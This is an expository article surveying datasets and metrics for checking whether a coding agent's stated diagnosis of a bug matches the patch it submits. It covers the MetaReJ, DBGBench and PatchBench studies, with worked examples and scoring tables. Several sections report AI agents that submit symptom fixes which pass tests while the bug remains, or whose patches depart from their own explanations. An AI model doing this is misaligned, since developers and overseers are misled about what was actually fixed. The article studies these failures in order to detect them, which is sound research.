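# Labeled datasets of diagnosis–fix mismatches for validating consistency metrics

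## What a diagnosis–fix mismatch is, and how a metric for it is tested

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix bugs in programs. Most recent tools use large language models, and many work as coding agents, in which the model searches a code base, runs commands, edits files and tries again until it submits a change. Along the way, the agent often explains in ordinary language what it identifies as the cause of the bug. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers need this explanation as well as the code before they trust a repair, and that a wrong explanation can warn them that the repair is unreliable. The warning works only if the explanation matches the code.

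A model's fix sometimes doesn't match its diagnosis. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 security bugs that an agent called PatchAgent had failed to patch in ten attempts each. In 9 of them, the model looked at the correct line first and then edited somewhere else.

A diagnosis–fix mismatch is a disagreement between the stated cause of a bug and the change offered as its fix. A consistency metric is an automatic procedure meant to detect such disagreement, and it should be tested on pairs already labeled as matched or mismatched before anyone relies on it. No public dataset appears to both label whether an agent's stated cause matches its own patch and report how well the main kinds of metric predict those labels. The available datasets label only the diagnosis, only the fix, or something closely related to the match between them,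 so a metric's score on them is only indirect evidence of how well it detects mismatches.

### One bug, two diagnoses, two patches

The following bug is invented. A web shop keeps a record of every registered user in a database, and copies of recently used records in a faster cache. One function loads a user's record and another greets the user by name.

```python
def load_profile(user_id):
    return cache.get(user_id)          # None if the record is not cached

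def greeting(user_id):
    profile = load_profile(user_id)
    return "Hello, " + profile.name    # crashes if profile is None
```

When the cache lacks a record, `load_profile` returns `None`, Python's value for missing data, and `greeting` crashes when it tries to read a name from it. Although the crash occurs in `greeting`, the fault is in `load_profile`, which should check the database before returning `None`. The shop's one test for this case requests the greeting for an uncached user and checks only that the program does not crash.

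A *diagnosis*, or root-cause claim, is a statement by a person or an AI system of which code is wrong and why it causes the failure. A *patch* is the code changes offered as the fix. The *developer fix* is the change that the project's maintainers accepted; in the shop, it adds a database lookup to `load_profile`. A *symptom patch* hides or blocks the visible failure but leaves its cause in place. In the shop, it would make `greeting` return a plain "Hello" whenever the profile is `None`. The test would then pass, but users whose records had dropped out of the cache would not see their names.

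Real bugs follow the same pattern. *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) describes one in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. One agent converted stray zeros into matrix objects in the file where the crash appeared, while another followed the execution trace upstream and corrected the code that had produced the zeros. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes another in Checkmk, a monitoring system. A refactoring replaced `None` with an empty list, and a check further down treated the list as real data and reported the link as down.

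The developer fix is a useful guide to what was wrong, though researchers differ in how far they trust it. Wang, Basque and colleagues used it to define the correct location when they counted PatchAgent's misses. But their expert raters later consulted it only as a reference when grading finished patches, because maintainers' fixes are often incomplete or address only the symptom.

Suppose an agent offers one of two diagnoses of the shop's bug. The true one attributes the bug to `load_profile`, which stops searching when the cache has no record. The false one attributes it to `greeting`, which doesn't handle users without a profile, although every registered user has one. Pairing each diagnosis with each of two patches gives four cases.

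| | Patch follows the diagnosis (matched pair) | Patch does not follow it (mismatched pair) |
|---|---|---|
| **True diagnosis:** `load_profile` never tries the database | `load_profile` now reads the database when the cache has no record. The bug is gone. | `greeting` now returns "Hello" when the profile is `None`. The crash is hidden. |
| **False diagnosis:** `greeting` ignores users without a profile | `greeting` now returns "Hello" when the profile is `None`. The crash is hidden. | `load_profile` now reads the database when the cache has no record. The bug is gone. |

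The same two patches appear in both rows, and each patch's label changes when the diagnosis changes. A pair is matched if the patch follows the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis is true, and mismatched if the patch contradicts the diagnosis, omits part of it or goes beyond it. The labels don't indicate whether a patch removes the bug, since each column contains one patch that removes it and one that hides it.

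The lower left cell is the easiest to mislabel. If an agent misunderstands a bug and writes a fix based on that misunderstanding, the diagnosis and fix match, however poor the result. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a close parallel. They had models write new tests along with their patches, and they warn that such a test can agree with the model's patch while both depart from what the developers intended.

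There is evidence that something like the lower right cell, a correct patch beside a false diagnosis, happens often. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), agents received a ready-made chain of causes for each bug. In a sample checked by hand, about half of the chains contained no cause near the fault, yet the agents repaired more bugs with the chains than without them. This shows that a good patch is weak evidence for the diagnosis that accompanies it, but not how often agents contradict their own diagnoses, because the chains came from outside the agents.

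*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the published scheme closest to the table. An "implementation discrepancy" occurs when an agent's reasoning supports the intended repair but the patch implements it incompletely or differently. A "reasoning discrepancy" occurs when the evidence does not adequately support the intended repair. The first corresponds roughly to the upper right cell. The second concerns the rows of the table, but differs from them because a poorly supported diagnosis may still be true.

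### What receives the label

So far, each pair of diagnosis and patch has had a single label. This is the simplest choice, but it works poorly when a diagnosis makes several points and a patch makes several changes. Suppose the agent writes that `load_profile` never queries the database and that `greeting` should also handle deleted accounts. Its patch adds the database lookup, does nothing about deleted accounts, and also changes the format of the shop's log files. The pair is mismatched because the patch omits a change the diagnosis called for and adds one it didn't mention, but a patch that ignored the diagnosis entirely would get the same label.

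Labelling each claim separately shows that the patch carries out the first claim and omits the second. To do this, annotators need a rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as the smallest self-contained proposition that a reader can judge true or false independently, so one sentence may hold several claims. It also defines a "targeted fix" as the part of a corrective edit that repairs the defect related to one false claim. The labels record whether each claim is true, but a false claim need not harm the patch. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one false claim, and they often succeeded because the agent later corrected itself or because the patch did not depend on the claim.

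Claim labels would still miss the altered log format, which no claim mentions. To catch it, an annotator has to start from the patch and check whether anything in the diagnosis calls for each block of changed lines. In the closest existing practice, Wang, Basque and colleagues had raters flag any patch that contained changes unrelated to the root cause and record each such edit, with their reasons, in a shared spreadsheet. The raters flagged 76 of 305 patches, and 65 of those 76 did repair the root cause. Excess edits are thus common in otherwise sound repairs, and a dataset that counts them as mismatches will contain many pairs whose central fix is correct. However, these raters compared each edit with the actual cause rather than a cause the agent had stated.

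An even smaller unit to label is a single step of an agent's work. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled whether each action followed from the thought immediately before it, but not whether the thought was true. In one misaligned step, an agent that had already found a plausible fix set out to refine it but submitted an empty one. It then continued until its 38th iteration, although the correct patch had been available at the sixth. Step labels cannot replace a label on the diagnosis–fix pair, because an agent may take a misaligned step mid-run and still end with a patch that fits its diagnosis.

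### Three families of metric

**Location-overlap metrics** measure how much the files, functions or lines named in the diagnosis overlap with those the patch edits. They require a list of the places named in the diagnosis and a list of the places edited, but the program doesn't have to be run. One simple version divides the number of places on both lists by the number on at least one. Applied to functions, this version gives the right answer in all four cells of the table. It fails when the patch makes the wrong change in the right place. For example, if the diagnosis says that `load_profile` should read the database, but the patch makes `load_profile` return an empty profile with no name, the overlap is complete even though the fix doesn't match the diagnosis.

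Agents make this sort of error often. *EviACT* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 failed repair runs. In 39.0% of them, the agent retrieved the right context and then made the wrong change. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 12 tasks that none of 19 agents had solved, although the developer fixes were short and confined to a single file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. Both studies define the right location by the task rather than by the agent's own diagnosis. They therefore show that a correct location doesn't guarantee a correct fix, but they don't give an error rate for overlap as a test of consistency. The opposite error is also possible. Shi and colleagues point out that a repair can legitimately differ in location from the root cause, for instance when it changes how later code handles a bad value. If an agent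 announces such a repair and carries it out, its diagnosis and fix match even though their overlap is low.

**Test-based metrics** evaluate a patch by running tests on the patched code. They need a program that builds and runs, the patch, and tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it. Shi and colleagues accept a repair if it resolves all the target failures and every test that passed before still passes. Researchers call a patch that passes the available tests "plausible", to distinguish it from a correct one. A substantial share of plausible patches can be incorrect. Wang, Basque and colleagues gave raters 305 patches that had all survived a replay of the original crash, the project's own tests and twelve hours of automated search for related crashes, and the raters judged 57 of them to be symptom fixes.

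A more basic problem with using program tests to detect mismatches is that they do not take the diagnosis as an input, and better tests would not change that. In the shop example, a stricter test that checks for the user's name would reject the "Hello" patch and accept the database lookup in both rows of the table, even though the rows have opposite labels. A test could help assess consistency if someone derived it from the diagnosis to check the behaviour the diagnosis calls for. A patch that carried out a false diagnosis could then pass, as it should, because the patch and the diagnosis match.

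**Judge-based metrics** use a language model to judge whether the patch matches the diagnosis, often with the bug report and surrounding code as context. Only these metrics can, in principle, compare what a change does with what the diagnosis says, and they work where no tests exist. In the tool built by Li and colleagues, a model first reconstructs the agent's rationale from the bug report and the log of its work, with the patch withheld so that the finished code cannot influence the reconstruction. A later stage compares the patch with that rationale. A patch that edits the expected location still fails if it omits required behaviour or reaches outside the intended scope.

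It is hard to know when the judge is right. Li and colleagues measured their tool by its effect on the agent, whose share of solved tasks rose from 56.2% to 63.2% with one model. That is good evidence that the feedback helps, but it does not show how many of the reported discrepancies were real. Someone would have to label them to find out. A judge that sees enough of the code to work out the true cause may also flag cases in the lower left cell of the table because the diagnosis is false, when the question was whether the patch follows the diagnosis.

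### Scoring a metric against labels

Testing a metric means comparing its output with the labels, where a "positive" is a mismatched pair. True positives (TP) are mismatched pairs that the metric flags, and false negatives (FN) are mismatched pairs that it misses. False positives (FP) are matched pairs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are matched pairs that it does not flag. The last column of the table below uses an invented trial of 100 pairs, 20 of them mismatched, in which the metric flags 25 pairs, 15 of them correctly (TP = 15, FP = 10, FN = 5, TN = 70).

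| Score | Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the pairs flagged, the share that are mismatched | 0.60 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the mismatched pairs, the share that the metric flags | 0.75 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Of the matched pairs, the share that the metric leaves unflagged | 0.88 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | Correlation of verdicts with labels: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, −1 is always wrong | 0.58 |
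| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | Agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce | 0.57 |

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The example treats the metric as one rater and the label as the other. They agree on 85 of 100 pairs and would agree on 65 by chance. Researchers use kappa mainly to report how well human annotators agree, and Fleiss's kappa extends it to more than two raters. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so the same raw agreement can give quite different values.

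Precision and recall can both be high for a metric that cannot tell the two classes apart. Tung and colleagues tested several detectors of false explanations, which are scored in the same way as detectors of mismatches. One of them, DrHall, prompts a model to judge whether its own earlier statement is untrue. On 431 explanations from one repair system, it had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.87, but a specificity of 0.00 and an MCC of −0.06. Of those explanations, 377 were wrong, so a program that flagged every one would have had the same precision and perfect recall. Tung and colleagues prefer MCC because it uses all four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

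The shop's table illustrates the same point for tests. If its four cells are treated as a dataset and the metric flags a pair whenever the stricter test fails, it flags both "Hello" patches, one in a mismatched pair and one in a matched pair. This gives one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative, so precision, recall and specificity are all 0.50 and MCC is 0, even though the test judged the quality of every patch correctly.

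All of this requires labels, which researchers can get in several ways. They can ask experts to judge whether the diagnosis matches the patch. They can correct a suspect claim and replay the agent to see whether the defect in the patch disappears. They can plant a bug so that they know its location in advance, or alter a true description so that it no longer fits its patch. They can also label the output of agents' ordinary work, which gives the most realistic pairs, but the labels then depend on how well the annotators agree.

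## Expert labels on the explanations that repair systems give

The simplest way to check a diagnosis is to ask people who can debug the program themselves. Researchers did this with human diagnoses before language models wrote any, and the results give some idea of how much competent people agree about the cause of a bug.

### Diagnoses from professional programmers

*Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) describes DBGBench, a dataset built by giving 27 real bugs to eleven professional software engineers and one researcher. The bugs came from two C programs, `find`, which searches for files, and `grep`, which searches for text. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code and a failing test. They named the places in the code needed to explain the failure, described its root cause and wrote a patch. This took them 29 working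 days in total, with an average of 32 minutes to diagnose each bug and 16 to patch it. Such labels are hard to collect. Of the 89 engineers invited, 12 finished, and in a pilot, five students produced a total of five patches in a whole day.

One of the bugs affects the command `find -mtime -2`, which should list files less than two days old but lists files exactly two days old. A helper function reads the minus sign and moves a shared pointer past it. When the program calls the function again, the pointer is already at the digit, so the sign is lost. Participants found several correct fixes, such as restoring the pointer after the first call or passing that call a copy of the pointer. One incorrect patch restored the pointer only after a minus sign and left `-mtime +2` broken. Paired with the diagnosis above, this patch would be a mismatch, because it fixes only part of the diagnosed problem.

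On average, about ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug's cause, and the others were less confident. For most bugs, more than 75% of participants independently named the same location as relevant. They agreed less on further locations. For the middle half of the bugs, between half and two thirds named the same second location, and between a third and a half named the same third one. These shares are not corrected for chance agreement. Chance matters little when people describe a cause in their own words, but Böhme and colleagues had to decide when two descriptions counted as the same.

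Fixes varied more, and for 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct patch differed conceptually from the developer fix. A dataset that treats the developer fix as the only right answer may therefore mislabel correct repairs and their explanations.

Of the 290 patches submitted, 282 made the failing test pass, but only 182 passed the researchers' code review. Of the other 108, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed the bug incompletely, 19 treated the symptom and 7 changed something they should have left alone, such as a third-party library. If about 85% of the diagnoses were correct and 37% of the patches were wrong, at least about a fifth of the debugging sessions combined a correct diagnosis with a wrong patch. This fraction can't be used as a mismatch rate, because a patch can follow its diagnosis and still break unrelated behaviour.

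The patches also show a weakness of location-overlap metrics. Böhme and colleagues merged the participants' accounts of each bug into one diagnosis. Only 200 of the 290 patches changed a statement named in that diagnosis, so the other 90 have zero overlap when it is counted by statement. For example, the developer fix for the `find` bug adds one line to save the pointer and another to restore it, but alters no existing statement. The fix follows the diagnosis, yet a metric that compared edited statements with named ones would flag it as a mismatch.

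Saarland University's *About DBGBENCH* offers the data from each session for download, including the participant's explanation, their patch, and a verdict on whether the patch is correct. The data contain hundreds of human diagnosis–fix pairs, but they cover only two programs. To use the pairs to test a consistency metric, someone would first have to judge whether each patch follows its writer's explanation.

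### A labelled set of AI explanations

Tung and colleagues had experts label explanations written by three AI repair systems. ThinkRepair prompts Code Llama 13B, an open model from Meta, with worked examples of reasoning and feeds test results back to it. MORepair further trains the same model on code changes and explanations of them. ReInFix is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that searches for useful material, such as variables and past changes, while it works on a bug. About three quarters of the explanations concern bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs, and the rest come from smaller collections in Java, Python and C++.

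The three systems produced 2,178 repairs. Tung and colleagues kept 1,756 after dropping incomplete and duplicate responses, which removed almost a third of MORepair's output.

| Repair system | Underlying model | Explanations | Labelled incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | Code Llama 13B | 431 | 377 | 87.5% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 406 | 57.1% |
| MORepair | Code Llama 13B | 614 | 434 | 70.7% |
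| All | | 1,756 | 1,217 | 69.3% |

A breakdown in the supplement lists 1,219 incorrect explanations because it includes two more from ThinkRepair, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. A bigger limitation is that Code Llama and GPT-4o are both over two years old, so these error rates are weak evidence about the explanations that current agents write.

Two annotators, each with three to five years' experience of programming and program repair, labelled every explanation independently. They saw the buggy program, the developer fix, the bug report, the tests that trigger the bug, and the system's explanation and patch. They chose "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they disagreed or either was unsure, a third annotator with more than five years' experience joined the discussion and the three reached a consensus. One label took one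 annotator about three minutes, and the whole set took 178 hours. The DBGBench participants needed about ten times as long to diagnose a bug, but they did not see a developer fix.

The annotators' agreement was 0.78 by Cohen's kappa. Tung and colleagues call this substantial, but it is moderate on the scale in their supplement. If both annotators used the two main labels in roughly the final proportions, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed on about 91% of the explanations and settled the other 160 or so by discussion.

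The Defects4J bug JacksonCore-8 is an example of what the experts had to judge. A Java function returns the text held in a buffer. When the text is stored as a single segment, the function returns that segment without checking whether it is null. ReInFix's explanation identified the missing check and proposed adding one, and its patch was correct. ThinkRepair's explanation treated returning the segment as the error, although the function should return the segment when it holds the text. Its patch was incorrect but passed every available test, so testing alone would not have distinguished the two repairs.

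The label covers the proposed fix as well as the cause. In another Defects4J case, Cli-19, the annotators marked MORepair's explanation correct because it described both the bug and how to fix it. A single yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish an explanation that finds the cause but suggests a poor fix from one that is wrong throughout.

### How MetaReJ looks for false explanations

Tung and colleagues built this set to test their own detector, MetaReJ. The detector has four steps and is modelled on an oral examination, in which an examiner questions a candidate about a claim and looks for contradictions.

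1. MetaReJ rewrites the buggy program into many variants. Some of its 60 transformations preserve the program's behaviour, for instance by turning a chain of conditions into nested ones. Others alter it, for instance by changing `>= 0` to `> 0`. MetaReJ keeps a behaviour-preserving variant only if it fails the same tests as the original, and a behaviour-altering variant only if it fails different ones.
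2. It selects five varied examples of each type and asks the model behind the repair system to explain how to fix each one. The prompt includes the system's original patch.
3. It asks the same model whether each new explanation applies to the original program. The answer should be yes if the explanation came from an equivalent variant and no if it came from an altered one.
4. It computes the share of answers that break this rule, and flags the original explanation if the share is above 0.5.

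With *N* variants of each type, the share, which Tung and colleagues call the violation score, is

violation score = (*r* + *a* + *u*/2) / 2*N*

where *r* is the number of explanations from equivalent variants that the model rejects, *a* is the number from altered variants that it accepts, and *u* is the number of "not sure" answers. Their illustration for JacksonCore-8 uses one variant of each type. ThinkRepair's model rejected the explanation it should have accepted and accepted the one it should have rejected, for a score of 1. ReInFix's model gave both expected answers, for a score of 0.

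Tung and colleagues argue that the violation score is a lower bound on the probability that the explanation is false. They assume that checking an explanation is easier than producing one, so a model that can explain the bug will also answer the follow-up questions correctly. Their measurements support the weaker claim that an unexpected answer strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the explanation is false, because the model gave the expected answers about 90% of the time when the original explanation was correct. The published error rates imply that MetaReJ flagged about 90 of the 539 correct explanations.

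A more serious limitation of MetaReJ as a consistency metric is that neither of its prompts contains the explanation under test. The follow-up questions depend on the buggy program, its variants and the patch. Two contradictory explanations attached to the same patch would therefore get the same score, apart from random variation in the model's answers. In the web shop example, MetaReJ would score the "Hello" patch the same way whether the agent had blamed `load_profile` or `greeting`. MetaReJ measures how reliably the model reasons about a particular bug, which is a useful clue to whether the model explained that bug correctly.

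### How well the detectors did

Tung and colleagues compared MetaReJ with three detectors designed for general question answering. SelfCheckGPT repeats the same question to the model several times and measures how well the new answers agree with the original. MetaQA has the model paraphrase its explanation and checks whether the paraphrases still hold. DrHall has the model judge whether its own statement is untrue. Tung and colleagues also tested a version of MetaReJ in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that none of the three repair systems uses, answers the yes-or-no questions in step 3.

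| Repair system | Detector | MCC | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | SelfCheckGPT | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| | MetaQA | −0.02 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| | DrHall | −0.06 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| | MetaReJ | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| | MetaReJ with Claude | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| ReInFix | SelfCheckGPT | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| | MetaQA | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
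| | DrHall | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| | MetaReJ | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| | MetaReJ with Claude | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| MORepair | SelfCheckGPT | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| | MetaQA | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| | DrHall | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| | MetaReJ | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| | MetaReJ with Claude | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

MetaReJ has the highest MCC on all three systems, but the 333% improvement that Tung and colleagues report is the rise from 0.09 to 0.39 on MORepair, which looks so large because the baseline was close to chance. On the scale in their supplement, MetaReJ's scores count as weak to moderate correlation. The precision of 0.91 in the table for MORepair also looks too high, since a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.72 imply about 0.86. MetaReJ uses about 33,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per ThinkRepair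 explanation, compared with about 1,100 for DrHall.

Both types of variant are necessary. When Tung and colleagues removed the altered variants, recall fell to between 0.11 and 0.31, so MetaReJ missed most false explanations. When they removed the equivalent variants, specificity on MORepair fell to 0.09, so MetaReJ flagged nearly every explanation.

Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the verifier made the results worse, even though it is a far stronger model than Code Llama 13B. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the new source of uncertainty that an outside verifier adds. Another possible cause is the altered variants. Changing `>= 0` to `> 0` in the JacksonCore-8 function leaves the missing null check in place, so an explanation of how to fix the variant might cover both faults. A capable verifier could reasonably accept that explanation for the original program, and MetaReJ would count the answer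 as a violation. Specificity fell on all three systems, as it would if this were the cause, but nobody has tested this possibility. The experiment does not measure how well Claude judges explanations, because Claude never saw the explanation under test.

On ThinkRepair, a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.875. SelfCheckGPT's 0.89 is barely better, and MetaQA's 0.87 is no better. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from published rates, which are rounded.

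| Detector, on ThinkRepair | Incorrect, flagged (TP) | Correct, flagged (FP) | Incorrect, missed (FN) | Correct, not flagged (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 377 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| DrHall | 369 | 54 | 8 | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 143 | 17 | 234 | 37 |
| MetaQA | 139 | 21 | 238 | 33 |
| MetaReJ with Claude | 283 | 22 | 94 | 32 |
| MetaReJ | 271 | 12 | 106 | 42 |

MetaReJ's flags are reliable, with 271 of 283 correct. The absence of a flag is much less reliable, since 106 of the 148 unflagged explanations, about seven in ten, are incorrect. On ReInFix, where correct and incorrect explanations are closer in number, about four in ten unflagged explanations are incorrect.

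### False explanations that match their patches

All of these scores depend on labels for whether the explanation is true. Two of ThinkRepair's repairs show how those labels can differ from labels for whether the explanation matches the patch.

The first concerns Lang-12, a bug in a Java function that builds random strings. The function fails to check whether its list of permitted characters is missing or empty. ThinkRepair's explanation was that a condition wrongly required both `start` and `end` to be zero, when either one should be enough. Its patch replaced "and" with "or". The explanation is false, but the patch implements it exactly, so this is a matched pair like those in the lower left cell of the web shop table. MetaReJ missed the error because the model's answers were consistent, all based on the same wrong idea.

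In Lang-40, a function converts two strings to upper case to test whether one contains the other regardless of case. ThinkRepair's explanation was that this comparison would cause a stack overflow, a crash when a program runs out of memory for nested function calls. Its patch kept the comparison and added a second one in lower case, which would not prevent such a crash. MetaReJ correctly flagged the explanation as false. A rater comparing the explanation with the patch would probably also call the pair mismatched, even though both concern the same line and so overlap completely.

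The dataset labels the explanations for both Lang-12 and Lang-40 as incorrect. A perfect consistency metric would flag Lang-40 but not Lang-12, so scoring it against these labels would count Lang-12 as a miss. Scoring it this way would also count a false alarm whenever the metric flagged a correct explanation whose patch did something other than what the explanation described.

The annotators also had access to the system's patch. A visibly bad patch may have made them more inclined to reject a vague explanation, and a good one may have led them to read it generously. If so, the labels partly reflect the patch, to an unknown degree. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how often a false explanation came with a correct patch, or a true one with an incorrect patch, though mismatches are most likely to be found in those cases. Tung and colleagues have released their dataset, so others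 could add match labels to it. At the same three minutes per label, with two annotators, that would take about another 178 hours.

### Correct reasoning with incorrect code

A count of this kind exists for a related task, in which models write new code from a description. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They collected 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from three models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 690 came from CoderEval, a set of Python functions to write, and 333 from feature requests in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. The researchers had human annotators judge the reasoning and used tests to check the code.

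| | Code passes its tests | Code fails its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning labelled correct | 185 | 56 |
| Reasoning labelled flawed | 25 | 757 |

Zhang and colleagues report that 11.9% of the programs that passed (25 of 210) came with flawed reasoning. They also state that 18.5% of the code was wrong despite correct reasoning, but their counts give 23.2% (56 of 241). This rate differed greatly between the tasks. Code failed after correct reasoning in 12 of 182 cases on CoderEval and in 44 of 59 on the new features, where a solution often needs substantial new code.

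Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to models that did not follow their own steps. If so, most of the 56 cases are mismatches, but they don't report how many pairs had code that departed from the reasoning. Some of the code may have followed every step and failed on a detail that the reasoning didn't cover. The 757 pairs in which both the reasoning and the code are wrong are even harder to classify. In one flawed chain of thought, the model left out a step that the task required, which was to create a missing folder. Code that also left out this step would fail its tests but match the reasoning.

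The two labels may also not be independent, because the annotators saw the results of running the code, including error messages, when they looked for faults in the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, the reasoning was labeled correct in every case where the program passed and flawed in every case where it failed, across all 230 cases. Such complete agreement is unlikely, which suggests that a failed test sometimes led annotators to find fault with the reasoning. If so, the table understates how often correct reasoning preceded bad code.

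The label "flawed" is broad as well. Zhang and colleagues trace 53.6% of the quality problems to the task description, which might, for example, leave out the name of a module the code must load. A model can reason sensibly from such a description and still receive the label. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 among four experts on the first 262 failed samples and averages above 0.7 for the four people who labelled the other 551. Those values measure agreement on what was wrong with the reasoning, not on whether the code followed it.

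### Explanations checked against the patch's own changes

The most direct comparison of an explanation with its patch comes from a small study of programs for quantum computers. In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 repair 18 real buggy programs and explain each repair. They used four prompts with different amounts of information about the bug, and rated one explanation per program and prompt, 72 in all.

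Two of the researchers independently answered nine yes-or-no questions about each explanation. For each of three elements (the bug's position, its cause and the change that repairs it), they judged whether the explanation was correct, whether it was complete and whether it was needlessly complex. They judged correctness against the reference fix, but completeness against GPT-5's own patch. The following counts, out of 72 explanations, combine the results for the four prompts.

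| | Position | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, judged by the reference fix | 51 | 51 | 28 |
| Complete, judged by the patch itself | 55 | 64 | 58 |
| Needlessly complex | 6 | 6 | 29 |

The labels for completeness of the change and completeness of position are both close to consistency labels. In 14 of the 72 explanations, the description of the change was incomplete, meaning the patch made changes that GPT-5's explanation left out. For position, the raters checked whether the explanation mentioned every place the patch modified, and 17 explanations did not. A location-overlap metric could be tested almost directly against the position labels, although 17 positive cases are too few for a precise score.

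The correctness row uses the reference fix as the standard instead, and only 28 explanations described the change correctly. With the fullest prompt, GPT-5 produced a patch that passed the tests for 17 of the 18 programs within five attempts, yet only 7 of the 18 explanations were correct about the change. Some of the rated patches may have failed, because the raters looked only at the first attempt. Some explanations probably also accurately described a valid repair that differed from the reference, as many correct patches did in DBGBench. Such an explanation would be marked incorrect even though it matched its patch.

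The raters agreed on 513 of 648 judgements (79.2%), with a kappa of 0.48. Yoshida and colleagues note that this kappa is comparable to the 0.55 in an earlier study of explanations for fault localisation, the task of finding the faulty code. It is well below the 0.78 that Tung and colleagues obtained, but the tasks differed. Tung's annotators answered one question, while the 0.48 pools the quantum raters' answers to nine narrow questions. There is no separate figure for the completeness of the change, so it is unclear whether people can judge completeness reliably. Yoshida and colleagues also acknowledge that limited knowledge of quantum programming may have led to some wrong ratings.

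Completeness covers only one direction of mismatch. The raters checked whether the explanation accounted for everything the patch changed, so an explanation that described all of those changes, plus one the patch never made, would still count as complete.

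## Expert labels on whether a patch removes the cause or the symptom

In another group of datasets, experts label the patch instead of the explanation. They work out what caused the bug, then decide whether the patch repairs that cause or only stops the visible failure. They can do this even if the system that wrote the patch never stated a cause. But because the label doesn't depend on what the system said, it doesn't show on its own whether the system did what it said it would do.

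### How experts labelled 305 security patches

The most detailed example is Wang, Basque and colleagues' comparison of two repair agents. Kumushi, their own agent, runs many variants of the crashing input, ranks the functions most likely to contain the fault and passes the top 20 to a language model. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, received the crashing input, the tests and the code, but no ranking. Both used GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on 178 security bugs in 30 C and C++ projects. Kumushi produced 152 plausible patches and Codex 153, so automatic checks could not distinguish the two agents.

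Eight graduate students with research experience in software security then labelled all 305 patches, with three raters for each bug. They worked in this order:

1. The raters rebuilt the program's environment, ran the crashing input and identified the root cause from the crash report and the program's behaviour.
2. Working alone, each rater labelled each patch as a root-cause fix or a symptom fix and wrote a justification that referred to the root cause.
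3. The rater searched the patch for changes unrelated to the root cause.
4. If both agents had patched the bug, the rater chose the better patch or called them equal.

The labelling took three rounds, and a majority vote decided each final label. The raters did not know which agent had written which patch. Wang and colleagues give a labelling time of about 16 minutes per patch, a figure from an earlier study.

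*PatchBench* (2026) gives an example of why the raters used the developer fix only as a reference. In one task from ARVO, a dataset of software vulnerabilities, the commit listed as the fix for a memory overflow only changed how the testing tool interpreted its inputs. The recorded input no longer caused a crash, but the overflow remained.

| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 152 | 153 |
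| Root-cause fixes | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Symptom fixes | 23 (15.1%) | 34 (22.2%) |
| Patches with unrelated changes | 43 (28.3%) | 33 (21.6%) |

The difference in root-cause fixes is not statistically significant, but the raters' preference for Kumushi in direct comparisons is (p = 0.0065). Of the 144 bugs for which both agents had a plausible patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch on 68 and Codex's on 39, and rated the other 37 pairs equal.

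These preferences are a poor substitute for labels of cause and symptom. Only 34 of Codex's patches were symptom fixes, so in at least half of Kumushi's 68 wins, Codex had also repaired the root cause. In those cases, the raters must have decided on other grounds, such as how precisely each patch targeted the defect or how many unrelated changes it made.

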